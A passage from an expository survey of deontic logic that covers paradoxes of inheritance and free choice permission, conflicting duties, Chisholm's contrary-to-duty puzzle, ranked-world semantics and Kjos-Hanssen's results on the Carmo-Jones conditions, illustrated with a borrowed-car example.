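4. Os (modus ponens, from 1 and 3)

It follows that Smith ought to have been robbed.

Castañeda and others argued that the premise, O(h & s), is a bad translation, since presumably nobody robs Smith in the acceptable worlds. The robbery is the circumstance in which Jones has a duty, and the duty is only to help. If we write this as a conditional obligation, O(h|s), the argument no longer has the premise it needs.

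This is a good answer for Jones, but a variant of the paradox is harder to dismiss. Suppose that Jane, a doctor, ought to know that a certain illness has no cure. People can know only what is true, so "Jane knows that there is no cure" implies that there is no cure. By inheritance, there ought to be no cure. We can't move the lack of a cure out of the obligation, because it is part of what Jane ought to know. If we make her duty conditional on there being no cure, the unwanted result returns once we use the fact that there is none to conclude that she ought to know it.

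A case by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also challenges the inference from "he ought to do A and B" to "he ought to do A". Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. Ideally, he would accept the invitation and write the review. But if he accepts, he almost certainly won't write it, which would be worse than declining. Many people think that he ought to accept and write, but that it is false that he ought to accept. Under inheritance, these judgments can't both be true, because accepting and writing entails accepting.

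Defenders of the inheritance rule reply that we change the context between the two judgements. We ignore Procrastinate's laziness when we say that he ought to accept and write the review, and take it for granted when we deny that he ought to accept. It does sound odd to say "He has to accept and write the review, but he doesn't have to accept". Cariani objects that the defenders need one explanation for Ross's letter and an unrelated one for Procrastinate, while his own theory treats both as failures of inheritance.

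In some logics, O(p & q) does not imply Oq. One is the logic in *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014), which defines obligation through preferences. This logic avoids the paradox, but axiom K also fails in it, so it loses a good deal of ordinary moral reasoning.

### Duties that nobody can break

The necessitation rule has an odd consequence that takes only two lines to derive:

1. r ∨ ¬r (tautology)
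2. O(r ∨ ¬r) (necessitation, from 1)

You are obliged either to return the car by noon or not to return it by noon. Everyone fulfils this duty whatever they do, so it may seem too trivial to worry about. Most logicians have treated the rule as a convenience that lets them use well-studied mathematics. Some read O as "it ought to be the case that", which makes line 2 sound less strange.

However, the rule also implies that something is always obligatory. Presumably there were no obligations before rational beings existed, yet standard deontic logic implies that there were some. Reading O as "it ought to be the case that" weakens this objection but also weakens the connection between O and what anyone has to do.

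Von Wright himself rejected the rule that every tautology is obligatory in 1951. Dropping it makes little difference if the logic keeps inheritance, under which anything that follows from an obligation is also obligatory. A tautology follows from anything, so a single real duty makes every tautology obligatory. It may be better to keep the rule and mark these duties as empty. If the language has an operator for what is settled, we can separate duties that someone could break from those that nobody could. *Deontic modality based on preference* instead restricts obligation to things that could be either true or false.

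### The assumption that obligations never conflict

Suppose you promised Jones that you would meet him now, and promised Smith that you would not. If j stands for "you meet Jones", you seem to be obligated both to meet Jones (Oj) and not to meet him (O¬j). The no-conflict axiom makes these obligations inconsistent.

Nor can we solve the problem just by deleting the axiom. Let q stand for anything at all, such as "you rob a bank".

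1. Oj (premise)
2. O¬j (premise)
3. j → (¬j → q) (tautology)
4. O(¬j → q) (inheritance, from 1 and 3)
5. Oq (axiom K, from 2 and 4)

Two conflicting promises would therefore oblige you to do anything, including rob a bank. No world satisfies both promises, so there are no acceptable worlds, and every statement is trivially true in all acceptable worlds.

The usual defence relies on a distinction, made famous by W. D. Ross, between having a reason to do something and being obliged to do it all things considered. If you have a lunch appointment and your child is choking, you have a reason to go to lunch, but all things considered you ought to take the child to hospital. Standard deontic logic is meant to describe only these final verdicts. This defence works well when one obligation overrides the other. It is less convincing when two promises of equal weight conflict, since someone may think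 that both remain binding and that you will do wrong whichever you keep. Whether such moral dilemmas exist is a question for ethics, but standard deontic logic excludes them by definition.

The language therefore fails the test of neutrality. People who believe in dilemmas can write Oj & O¬j, but they contradict themselves by doing so. The assumption also constrains the other deontic terms. Without it, the same act could be both obligatory and forbidden, and some obligatory acts would not be permitted.

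Some weaker logics allow conflicting obligations. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) starts from one that Brian Chellas devised. Chellas's logic gives each world a collection of sets of worlds, rather than a single set of acceptable worlds, and Op is true if the worlds where p holds form one of those sets. The worlds where you meet Jones can form one set and the worlds where you don't can form another, so both promises can bind you without obliging you to rob a bank. But inheritance still holds, so Ross's paradox remains.

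Weakening the logic also blocks some good inferences. Suppose that, besides your two promises, you ought to visit Tom, and that you ought to give him a letter if you visit him. You would expect to conclude that you ought to give him the letter, but this doesn't follow in these logics. Some logicians have responded with "adaptive" logics, which suspend the standard rules only for the obligations that conflict.

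### Obligation as what prevents a violation

Alan Ross Anderson and the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger independently found a way to define obligation without a special operator for it, using the necessity operator □ and one new letter. In Anderson's version, v means "some norm has been violated" and Op is short for □(¬p → v). "You ought to return the car by noon" then means that, necessarily, if you don't return it by then, some norm has been violated. In Kanger's version, d means "all normative demands are met" and Op is short for □(d → p). The two versions are equivalent if d means ¬v. They need one special axiom, ◇d, which means that it is possible to meet all the demands.

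Every theorem of standard deontic logic follows from this definition, along with some new ones. One is Op → ◇p, the principle that "ought" implies "can". If p is obligatory, p is true in every possible world where all demands are met. By the special axiom there is at least one such world, so p is possible. Another is □p → Op, which makes everything necessary obligatory, not only the truths of logic.

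The definition makes calculation easier because it lets people use existing methods for the logic of necessity. As an explanation of obligation, it risks circularity, since a violation is presumably a failure to do something obligatory. Anderson at first took v to mean something like liability to a sanction. This may avoid the circle, but it's doubtful that every failure to do what we ought to do carries a penalty.

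The definition also gives the wrong result for duties that exist because other people behave badly. A parent may have a duty to lock the front door at night. But if d means that everyone has always met every demand, there has never been a thief in any world where d is true, and people there can leave their doors unlocked. If p stands for "the parent locks the door", □(d → p) is then false, so under the definition the parent has no such duty.

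### Separating actions, norms and facts

The operator O applies to sentences, but what we require of people is usually that they do something. In Goranko, in *How deontic logic ought to be*, the logician Valentin Goranko argues that many of the field's problems come from using one kind of formula for things that behave differently. His language has three sorts of expression, each with its own grammar:

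| Sort | Example | What can be said of it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Returning the car | Someone performs it |
| Norm | The requirement that you return the car | It is in force, and people comply with it or violate it |
| Proposition | You returned the car; the requirement is in force | It is true or false |

Deontic operators apply to actions and form norms. One can then form a proposition from a norm, for example that it is in force or that a certain person is complying with it. This grammar separates a norm from a description of it, a distinction von Wright credited to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius.

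Special rules lead from one sort of expression to another. In one of Goranko's examples, Pippi is 21 and is buying beer from the local liquor store:

1. Pippi is buying beer from the store. (proposition about an action)
2. Anyone over 20 is permitted to buy beer there. (norm)
3. Pippi is over 20. (factual proposition)
4. Pippi is permitted to buy beer there. (norm, from 2 and 3)
5. Pippi's purchase is legal. (proposition about compliance, from 1 and 4)

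Standard deontic logic cannot express the difference between line 4 and line 5, or name the person who has the permission.

Goranko claims that his language blocks many of the paradoxes because they rely on illegitimate steps between sorts, but he leaves the demonstration to future work. Von Wright had similarly blamed Ross's paradox on confusing norms with propositions about norms. On his view, a norm requiring p doesn't imply a norm requiring p or q.

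The separation doesn't settle the matter by itself. Goranko's language includes actions of the form "see to it that p", so "ought" can still apply indirectly to almost any state of affairs. The language also includes choices between actions, such as mailing the letter or burning it. But his semantics specifies which norms are in force only for simple actions, and leaves open how to extend this to choices. It therefore doesn't yet determine whether a duty to mail the letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it.

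Goranko's models also require every obligatory action to be permitted and no permitted action to be forbidden. He calls these constraints natural, but together they rule out an action that is both obligatory and forbidden. Someone who has promised one friend to do something and another friend not to do it therefore still can't describe her situation as a conflict of duties.

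## Permission: not forbidden, licensed, or free to choose

Standard deontic logic has only one kind of permission. An act is permitted if it isn't forbidden. A host who says "You may have tea or coffee" usually means more than this. She is expressly allowing either drink and leaving the choice to her guest.

### Silence and licence

Von Wright distinguished two senses of "permitted". An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm expressly allows it. He thought, for example, that when a new technology makes possible acts that legislators have never considered, those acts are neither legally permitted nor legally forbidden. Gustafsson (2020), in *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive*, replies that people would normally consider such acts legal. He prefers the example of a state of nature, where there is no law and so nothing is either legally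 forbidden or legally permitted.

Anyone who writes a program to apply rules has to decide whether it should test for weak or strong permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park with two rules. One forbids vehicles to enter, the other requires emergency vehicles to enter, and neither is given priority. When an ambulance arrives, a cautious program derives neither a duty to enter nor a duty to stay out, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. The driver might think that the park's managers have left the decision to her, when they have given her contradictory instructions. She would get the same answer if the rules didn't mention vehicles at all. A program that tested for strong permission would find none in either case, which would at least show that the rules need attention.

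People who write rules also need a concept of strong permission so that they can state exceptions. Suppose U-turns are forbidden at traffic lights unless there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. In a language that can express only duties, the closest you can get to this exception is a rule that requires a U-turn where there is a sign. If that rule is the stronger one, every driver who reaches the sign has to turn round. If nobody has ranked the rules, they conflict, and the U-turn is only weakly permitted. Governatori and colleagues therefore add rules that can defeat a prohibition without creating a duty. The time needed to compute the consequences still grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

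Weak permission also depends on the choice of logic. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre point out in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* that weak permission comes from the absence of norms, so the fewer obligations a logic lets us derive, the more acts are weakly permitted. If a programmer switches to a weaker logic to avoid a paradox about obligation, some forbidden acts may become permitted even though no rule has changed.

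Strong permissions don't always combine. Alice may be allowed to drink and allowed to drive without being allowed to drink and drive. Olszewski and colleagues count something as strongly permitted if it follows from the norms that impose duties together with at most one express permission, so Alice's two permissions can't be combined. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also describes "dynamic" permission, an idea used in several works. An act is dynamically permitted if forbidding it would stop someone from using an express permission. For example, if a library expressly allows its members to borrow the books in a certain room, they are dynamically permitted to enter it.

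### Tea or coffee

"You may work or relax" normally gives someone permission to work and permission to relax. Von Wright noticed that his logic did not reflect this. Let t stand for "you have tea" and c for "you have coffee", and let P be short for ¬O¬, or "not forbidden". In standard deontic logic, P(t ∨ c) is true if you have tea or coffee in at least one acceptable world, so it can be true even when coffee is forbidden.

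The obvious remedy is to add the missing inference as an axiom, P(p ∨ q) → (Pp & Pq), for any p and q. Let b stand for "you rob a bank".

1. t → (t ∨ b) (tautology)
2. Pt → P(t ∨ b) (inheritance, from 1)
3. P(t ∨ b) → (Pt & Pb) (the new axiom)
4. Pt → Pb (from 2 and 3)

Step 2 uses the inheritance rule for obligation. If the disjunction "have tea or rob a bank" were forbidden, having tea would be forbidden too. So if having tea isn't forbidden, the disjunction isn't either.

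So if you may have tea, you may rob a bank. You may also leave without paying for the tea, which means you have no duty to pay. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, call this the permission explosion problem. In standard deontic logic the new axiom leads to a contradiction, because that logic makes every tautology obligatory. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so tautologies are permitted, and by the new axiom so is everything else. That includes the negations of the tautologies, which means the tautologies aren't obligatory.

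### A separate operator

The derivation works in any logic with inheritance and the ordinary "or". Governatori and Rotolo keep the ordinary "or" and give up inheritance for permission. An example from Olszewski and colleagues gives an independent reason to do this for strong permission. If one medicine is safe only when taken with another, a doctor can permit a patient to take both without permitting her to take the first alone.

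Dropping inheritance isn't enough, however. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a dinner at which etiquette allows guests to eat or to talk, but forbids them to talk while eating. With the unrestricted axiom, talking is permitted, and as soon as a guest starts to eat it is also forbidden. They therefore introduce a separate operator for strong permission, written S here, with two more cautious axioms:

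- (S(p ∨ q) & O¬p) → Sq. If one of the alternatives is forbidden, the other is strongly permitted.
- (S(p ∨ q) & Pp & Pq) → (Sp & Sq). If neither is forbidden, both are strongly permitted.

For a guest who is eating, talking is forbidden, so the first axiom yields a strong permission to eat.

These axioms prevent the explosion, but they blur the difference between what is not forbidden and what is expressly permitted. Governatori and Rotolo let logically equivalent formulas replace each other. Having tea is equivalent to either having tea and whistling or having tea and not whistling. So if your host expressly permits tea and nothing forbids whistling while you have it, you have a strong permission to have tea and whistle, even though she never mentioned whistling.

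Van De Putte's *Free choice permission in STIT* defines free choice without deriving it from permission of an "or" statement. When a waiter tells Jane that she may take an apple or a pear, she has a free choice if she may see to it that she takes an apple and no pear, and may also see to it that she takes a pear and no apple. Permission to take an apple doesn't give her a free choice between taking an apple and robbing a bank, because nobody has permitted the robbery. A free choice between the two fruits also doesn't entitle her to take both.

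*Free choice permission is strong permission* (Asher and Bonevac 2005) also treats free choice as a matter of meaning, but it lets further information defeat the inference. This fits how people talk. If your host says "You may have tea or coffee, but I can't remember which", you don't conclude that you may have coffee.

### A different "or", or a cooperative speaker

Another way to stop the derivation is to change the meaning of "or". *State-based Modal Logics for Free Choice* (2023) studies a logic in which sets of worlds, rather than single worlds, support formulas. A set supports "tea or coffee" if it consists of two parts, which may overlap, and you have tea in every world of one part and coffee in every world of the other. This alone changes little, because one of the parts may be empty. But the logic also has a symbol that requires a set to be non-empty. If neither part may be empty,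 the set must contain both worlds with tea and worlds with coffee, and "You may have tea or coffee" implies that you may have tea and that you may have coffee.

The justification for the extra requirement is the psychological hypothesis that people tend to disregard cases in which a sentence is true only because something is empty. *Teams, Truthmakers, Translations* (2026) describes this kind of "or" as having "a conjunctive flavour" because it combines alternatives. The explosion now fails at line 1, since a set of worlds in which you have tea may contain none in which you rob a bank. However, "p, therefore p or q" is no longer valid for formulas with the extra requirement. The logic also explains why "It might be raining or snowing" suggests that each is possible, even though that sentence is not about permission.

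*A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission* (Schulz 2005) explains the inference by what listeners assume about the speaker, rather than by the meaning of the sentence. They assume that she knows what is permitted and is following the ordinary maxims of cooperative conversation. Roughly, if only tea were allowed, a helpful host would have said "You may have tea". Since she mentioned coffee too, her guest infers that either is allowed. This explains why the inference disappears when she admits that she can't remember which is allowed. It also disappears when the sentence is negated, as it did in von Fintel's example of the tie and the scarf. "You may not have tea or coffee" normally forbids both.

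*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), which uses free choice to test language models, still finds no consensus on how to treat it. But people who translate rules into formulas don't need a consensus to write Pt & Pc for the choice between tea and coffee, and add O¬(t & c) if the guest may not have both. They can't safely copy the English "or" into the formula.

### Which concept is basic?

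We can define "obligatory" as "not permitted not to", instead of defining permission in terms of obligation. Von Wright started from permission in 1951, while most logicians now start from obligation. Gustafsson argues that both definitions are wrong.

His argument relies on moral error theory, the view that all moral claims are false. An error theorist denies that you are obliged to keep your friend's car, and also denies that you are morally permitted to return it. On the usual definition she contradicts herself, because if you aren't obliged to keep the car, you are permitted to return it. Error theory may well be mistaken, but it doesn't seem to rest on a misunderstanding of the word "permitted". According to Gustafsson, a permissible act is one that conforms to the moral law, so there must be a moral law for it to conform to, whereas an act can fail to be forbidden even if no such law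 exists.

One could reply that "permissible" only means "not forbidden", so error theorists should accept that everything is permissible. Gustafsson answers that saying everything is permissible differs from saying that acts have no moral status at all. This seems right, although someone who uses "permissible" in this weak sense could describe the difference in other words.

He proposes these definitions instead:

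- An act is obligatory if it is permissible to do it and not permissible not to do it.
- An act is forbidden if it is not permissible to do it and permissible not to do it.

To see why he takes permissibility as basic, compare three extreme views:

| View | Obligatory acts | Permissible acts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is allowed and nothing is required | None | All |
| Error theory | None | None |
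| Everything is required and nothing is allowed | All | None |

Error theory and the view that everything is allowed both imply that nothing is obligatory and nothing is forbidden. They differ about what is permissible, so defining permissibility in terms of obligation or prohibition would lose that difference. But the same method counts against Gustafsson's own definition, because error theory and the view that everything is required both imply that nothing is permissible, yet differ about what is obligatory.

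Gustafsson accepts this. If everything is required, every act is both obligatory and forbidden, and his definitions rule out moral dilemmas of this kind. Suppose you are obliged to meet Jones and also obliged not to meet him. Not meeting him would then be impermissible by the first obligation and permissible by the second. Gustafsson notes that philosophers disagree about whether dilemmas are conceivable, and he defends his definitions only on the assumption that dilemmas are inconceivable.

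So his argument gives people who believe in dilemmas a reason to take both obligation and permissibility as basic, rather than to define obligation in terms of permissibility. A language for people with opposed moral views should probably also take both as basic, since this requires only one extra symbol and those who think the concepts are interdefinable can add an axiom.

### Ideal and awful situations

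Glavaničová and Pascucci (2021), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Right*, start from what is ideal and what is awful according to a community's moral values, rather than taking obligation or permission as basic. In an ideal situation people realize all of those values, and in an awful one they realize none.

The idea developed from a proposal by Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn, who defined the obligatory as what holds in every ideal situation and fails in at least one that is less than ideal. On this definition tautologies are no longer obligatory, because they never fail. Later logicians strengthened the second condition, so that the obligatory fails in every bad situation. This meant replacing "less than ideal" situations with awful ones, because people can meet a duty even when the situation is less than ideal. For example, everyone in a village might pay their debts while a serial killer is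 at large.

Glavaničová and Pascucci study nine systems and give general definitions that also cover conditional duties. In the stronger systems, the definitions for unconditional cases amount to this:

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| p is obligatory | p is true in every ideal situation and false in every awful one |
| p is explicitly permitted | p is true in some ideal situation and false in some awful one |
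| p is implicitly permitted | p is true in some ideal situation or false in some awful one |

Implicit permission is the absence of a duty not to do something. Explicit permission implies implicit permission, but not the other way round. The name "explicit" is misleading, because the definition doesn't require anyone to have given permission, so an act could be explicitly permitted even in a community with no rule book.

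The definition of obligation also implies that people break every duty in every awful situation, which is sometimes impossible. A nurse may have a duty to give a patient a drug and a duty not to give him a double dose. She can't break both, because she would have to give him both no dose and two doses. So if there are any awful situations at all, the definition can't make both duties obligatory. It can require her to give exactly one dose, but it doesn't then follow that she must give at least one. Glavaničová and Pascucci themselves point out that their definitions don't cover duties that arise from a breach.

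### Thirteen situations and a red tie

In *"Must" people reason logically with "permission" in daily situations?* (2024), Wong, Yang and colleagues, psychologists and logicians at KU Leuven, try to represent the meanings of many normative words in one scheme and compare it with how people use them. The scheme classifies situations by whether doing something brings praise, blame or neither, what not doing it brings, and which option is preferable. Praise is always better than a neutral response, which is always better than blame. If both options bring praise, or both bring blame, either may be better or they may be equal. This leaves thirteen possible situations.

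Each word gets a string of thirteen digits, with a 1 for every situation to which the word applies. The act is worse than its omission in the first five situations, equally good in the next three, and better in the last five.

| Word | String |
|---|---|
| Obligatory | 0000000000111 |
| Preferable | 0000000011111 |
| Permissible | 0001111111111 |
| Optional | 0001111111000 |
| Forbidden | 1110000000000 |

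One word implies another if the second has a 1 wherever the first does. Readers can check from the table that "obligatory" implies "preferable", which implies "permissible". The strings are hard to proofread, though. In Wong and colleagues' own table, "required" in the philosopher Alexius Meinong's scheme has the string that "forbidden" has here, apparently by mistake.

To test the scheme, they ran three rounds of an online experiment, each with 50 native English speakers aged 18 to 45. Participants saw a sentence such as "It is obligatory for students to wear a red tie" above a picture of eight students, in which none, one, three, four, five, seven or all of them wore a red tie. They rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the sentence described the picture well. Each round paired six or seven sentences with all seven pictures. The later rounds used other wordings, such as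 "must" and "There is an obligation".

Most of the results fitted the predictions. Agreement with "obligatory" and "permitted" rose with the number of students wearing ties, and was generally higher for "permitted". Ratings for "preferable" lay between those for the obligation words and the permission words. Agreement with "optional" rose and then fell as the number increased.

"Non-optional" was an exception. The scheme applies it to both the obligatory and the forbidden, so people should have accepted it when nobody wore a tie as well as when everyone did, but they treated it much like "obligatory". Agreement with "There is an exemption for students to wear a red tie" also rose before it fell, perhaps because the wording suggests that only some students are exempt. Participants reported little confidence in their understanding of "released" and "impropriety".

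Wong and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it supports the scheme only weakly. The pictures show what students wear, not which rule they are under or whether anyone praises or blames them. Eight students without ties might all be breaking a rule that requires ties. The ratings therefore measure how well a rule matches people's behaviour and don't test most of the distinctions among the thirteen situations. The scheme also can't distinguish weak from strong permission. If wearing a tie and not wearing one both bring neither praise nor blame, the string is the same whether the school expressly allows ties or has never mentioned them.

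## Conditional duties, exceptions and duties that follow a breach

The borrower who keeps the car past noon has a duty to phone, but only because she has broken her duty to return it by then. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. Duties to apologize, pay fines and compensate others for wrongdoing are common examples. Standard deontic logic has no good way to express such duties, and attempts to repair it depend on what "if" means in a moral rule.

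### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the problem in 1963. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours and who ought, if he goes, to tell them he is coming. The same problem arises in the car example if we add that your friend works nights and sleeps until noon, so you shouldn't disturb her without a reason.

- You ought to return the car by noon.
- If you return it by noon, you ought not to phone.
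- If you do not return it by noon, you ought to phone.
- You do not return it by noon.

These sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A good translation should preserve both features. With r for "you return the car by noon" and t for "you telephone", the obvious translation gives this result:

1. Or (premise)
2. O(r → ¬t) (premise)
3. ¬r → Ot (premise)
4. ¬r (premise)
5. O¬t (axiom K, from 1 and 2)
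6. Ot (modus ponens, from 3 and 4)
7. ¬O¬t (no-conflict axiom, from 6)

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other.

O stands in front of the whole conditional in line 2 but inside the conditional in line 3. Giving both conditionals the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences redundant.

Suppose we write both conditional duties with O in front of the whole conditional. If r means that you return the car and t means that you phone, the duty to phone after a breach becomes O(¬r → t). But r → (¬r → t) is a tautology, so O(¬r → t) follows from Or by inheritance. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if you don't return the car, you sell it. So O(¬r → t) is much too weak to express a duty to phone.

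If O instead stands inside both conditionals, "If you return it, you ought not to phone" becomes r → O¬t. A material conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so both this formula and r → Ot follow from the mere fact that you keep the car.

| "If you return it, you ought not to phone" | "If you do not return it, you ought to phone" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(r → ¬t) | ¬r → Ot | Contradiction |
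| O(r → ¬t) | O(¬r → t) | The rule about phoning after a breach follows from the duty to return the car |
| r → O¬t | ¬r → Ot | The rule against phoning follows from the fact that you keep the car |
| r → O¬t | O(¬r → t) | Both rules are redundant |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone in the field now agrees with Chisholm that O and the material conditional are not enough to express a contrary-to-duty obligation. Chisholm's puzzle did much to make deontic logic a subject of its own rather than a branch of the logic of necessity.

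### Ranking the worlds

Standard deontic logic classes every world in which you keep the car as unacceptable, and it doesn't rank the worlds where you phone above those where you don't. To describe the next best outcome, a language needs a way to express degrees of better and worse among unacceptable worlds.

Bengt Hansson (a different philosopher from Sven Ove Hansson) proposed in 1969 that we rank the worlds from best to worst, and David Lewis developed the idea in the 1970s. O(q|p) is true when q holds in all the best p-worlds, the best of the worlds in which p is true. An unconditional obligation Oq is true when q holds in all the best worlds without restriction. The four possible worlds in the car case might rank like this:

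| Rank | Do you return the car by noon? | Do you phone? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes |
| Worst | No | No |

You return the car in the best world, so Or is true. You don't phone in the better of the two worlds where you return the car, so O(¬t|r) is true. You phone in the better of the two worlds where you keep it, so O(t|¬r) is true. All three formulas can be true even if you actually keep the car, because the actual world can be the third-best or the worst.

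The sentences are also independent. Swapping the two lowest worlds removes only the duty to phone after a breach. Swapping the two highest removes only the duty not to phone after returning the car, and moving the third world to the top removes only the duty to return the car.

People who deny that duty always requires the best outcome can rank worlds by how well everyone in them complies with duty, rather than by how good the consequences are. But there must be some best p-worlds. If every p-world is worse than some other p-world, "q holds in all the best p-worlds" is trivially true for any q, so everything is obligatory given p.

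The ranking also allows exceptions. In standard deontic logic, O(p → q) implies O((p & s) → q) for any s, so no additional circumstance cancels a conditional duty. With ranked worlds, O(q|p) doesn't imply O(q|p & s). You ought to return the car, but if your friend is drunk when you arrive, the best of the remaining worlds may be ones in which you keep the keys until morning.

### From conditional duties to actual ones

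Someone who has kept the car wants to know what she ought to do, not only what she ought to do given this or that. Moving from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one is called detachment, and it comes in two forms:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q|p), infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q|p), infer Oq.

Factual and deontic detachment lead to opposite conclusions in the car case. You don't return the car, so by factual detachment you ought to phone. But you ought to return it, so by deontic detachment you ought not to phone. A language that has both rules without limits therefore reproduces Chisholm's contradiction, however it defines O(q|p).

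Deontic detachment is valid for ranked worlds. If you return the car in all the best worlds, those are also the best of the worlds in which you return it, so you don't phone in them. Factual detachment fails, because keeping the car doesn't change which worlds are best. On this ranking, you still have an unconditional duty not to phone, even at one o'clock, when your friend is waiting for her car.

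Philosophers who favour factual detachment find this unhelpful. They treat "if p, you ought to do q" as an ordinary but non-material conditional with an "ought" in its second part. Usually they choose one that is true when the second part holds in the p-worlds most like the actual world. In their view, the rule against phoning describes an ideal course of events and doesn't guide someone who has already departed from it.

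A case that James Forrester published in 1984 makes their position look much worse. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and that he is going to kill her. Factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently. Since nobody can kill gently without killing, inheritance then implies that he ought to kill her. Giving up inheritance blocks only this last step, so Doe still has a duty to kill her gently. But he can still spare his mother, and his intention to do something terrible shouldn't give him a duty to do something slightly less terrible. Ranked worlds handle this case well, because the best of the worlds in which he kills her are those in which he does it gently, but in the best worlds overall he doesn't kill her at all.

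Many defenders of deontic detachment accept a restricted form of factual detachment, □p & O(q|p) → Oq, where □p means that p is settled and nobody can now change it. Doe can still put the knife down, so he has no duty to kill gently. If it is five to twelve and you are two hours' drive away, it is settled that you won't be back by noon, so you ought to phone.

These answers are right, but they raise a problem. If Or stays true after it is settled that you'll be late, deontic detachment still yields O¬t, which contradicts the duty to phone. One solution is to restrict "ought" to the worlds that are still possible. You are late in all of them, so Or becomes false as soon as it is settled that you will break the duty. Being late even becomes obligatory, in the trivial sense in which every tautology is. The language then needs another device, such as attaching times to obligations, to record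 that you have done something wrong.

In a 2000 review, Jaap Hage argued that people want to use deontic logic to reason both about what would ideally happen and about what to do in the real world. He thought one logic could hardly do both unless it had a separate part for each, and mentioned a system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that has such parts.

### Conditions that look harmless

Carmo and Jones published their system in 1997 and revised it in 2002, 2013 and 2022. Instead of ranking worlds, they assign to each context a collection of things that are obligatory in it. A context is a set of worlds, such as all those in which you keep the car. They then lay down conditions on these collections. The 1997 system has five:

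| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| (a) | Nothing impossible is obligatory. |
| (b) | If two propositions are true in the same worlds within a context, both are obligatory there or neither is. |
| (c) | If two things are obligatory in a context, so is their combination. |
| (d) | If something is obligatory in a narrow context, then in any wider one it is obligatory either to do it or to be outside the narrow context. |
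| (e) | If something is obligatory in a context, it remains obligatory in any narrower context in which it is still possible. |

Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen's *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020) showed that (e) conflicts with the other conditions, though each sounds reasonable. He asked why breaching one duty should create a duty to do something else that we know nothing about.

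Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, proves that conditions (a), (b), (d) and (e) have exactly this result. In the car case, the argument can go like this:

1. You ought to return the car. (premise)
2. Given that you return it or don't phone, you ought to return it. (from 1 by (e))
3. You ought to return it or phone. (from 2 by (d))
4. Given that you don't return it, you ought to return it or phone. (from 3 by (e))
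5. Given that you don't return it, you ought to phone. (from 4 by (b))

We wanted this conclusion, but the proof doesn't depend on anything about phone calls. The same reasoning shows that once someone breaks a duty, everything still possible is obligatory. If we replace "phone" with "sell the car" throughout, it follows that a borrower who is late ought to sell the car. If we replace it with "not phone", it follows that the borrower ought not to phone.

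Adding condition (c) produces a contradiction. Given that you keep the car, phoning and not phoning would both be obligatory, so by (c) it would be obligatory to do both, which (a) rules out. The 1997 system therefore can't contain a duty that someone could break in two different ways. Kjos-Hanssen proves that with finitely many worlds, the system has only three kinds of model. Either nothing is obligatory, or the only obligations are ones that nobody could break, or there is a single forbidden world and the only real duty is to avoid it. Someone who keeps the car can either phone or not phone, and a model that includes both possibilities can't contain even the simple duty to return the car. The system therefore can't represent this example, although it was designed for duties that follow a breach.

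The later versions weaken (c) to cover only duties that someone can fulfil together. They also include condition (f), under which anything obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the context that combines them. Kjos-Hanssen derives a different anomaly for the 2022 system, using only (b), (e) and (f). James is taking an exam graded A, B, C, D or F.

1. Given that he gets A or B, it ought to be A. (premise)
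2. Given that he gets C or D, it ought to be C. (premise)
3. Given A or B, it ought to be A or C. (from 1 by (b), since C is not among the possibilities)
4. Given C or D, it ought to be A or C. (from 2 by (b))
5. Given A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C. (from 3 and 4 by (f))
6. Given B, C or D, it ought to be A or C. (from 5 by (e))
7. Given B, C or D, it ought to be C. (from 6 by (b))

So if James can't get an A, he ought to get a C rather than a B. In another version, a man who can't marry the woman he likes best ought to stay single, even though he also likes her sister.

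If worlds are ranked by grade in the usual order, lines 1 to 5 are all true, but line 6 is false because B is the best remaining grade. "A or C" was obligatory in the wider context only because A was the best grade. The argument goes wrong because condition (e) keeps this obligation even when A is no longer available.

Few people would notice this by reading condition (e) or by checking the conditions one at a time, because the harm comes from combining them. Kjos-Hanssen proves that none of the five conditions in the 1997 list follows from the other four, so none could have been dropped as redundant. He reports that Carmo and Jones had seen that (b), (d) and (e) might cause trouble together. He found the main argument about grades by studying the output of a computer algebra script from a term paper he wrote in 1996, and he has verified all the results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.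 Lean can check that the conditions lead to line 7, but not that line 7 is absurd, which takes an understanding of exams.

Some combinations of the conditions avoid the explosion. Kjos-Hanssen describes the smallest model that contains a duty and a back-up duty and satisfies (b). It also satisfies (a), (c), (e) and (g), a further condition that lets obligations form chains. In this model, a duty to return the car doesn't imply a duty to return it or phone, so the explosion can't start. The drawback is that inheritance fails.

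### Norms as rules

So far O(t|¬r) has been a sentence that is true or false. In input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, a norm is a rule with no truth value. It consists of a pair of formulas, a condition and a requirement. The system takes the facts as input and produces the obligations as output. This gives another answer to Jørgensen's dilemma, because ordinary logic has to apply only to the facts and the requirements.

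The car case has three norms: (always, r), (r, ¬t) and (¬r, t). Suppose the input is ¬r, the fact that you don't return the car.

1. Take the facts and everything that follows from them logically.
2. Find the norms whose conditions are among the results. These are (always, r) and (¬r, t).
3. Collect their requirements, r and t, with whatever follows from those. This is the output.

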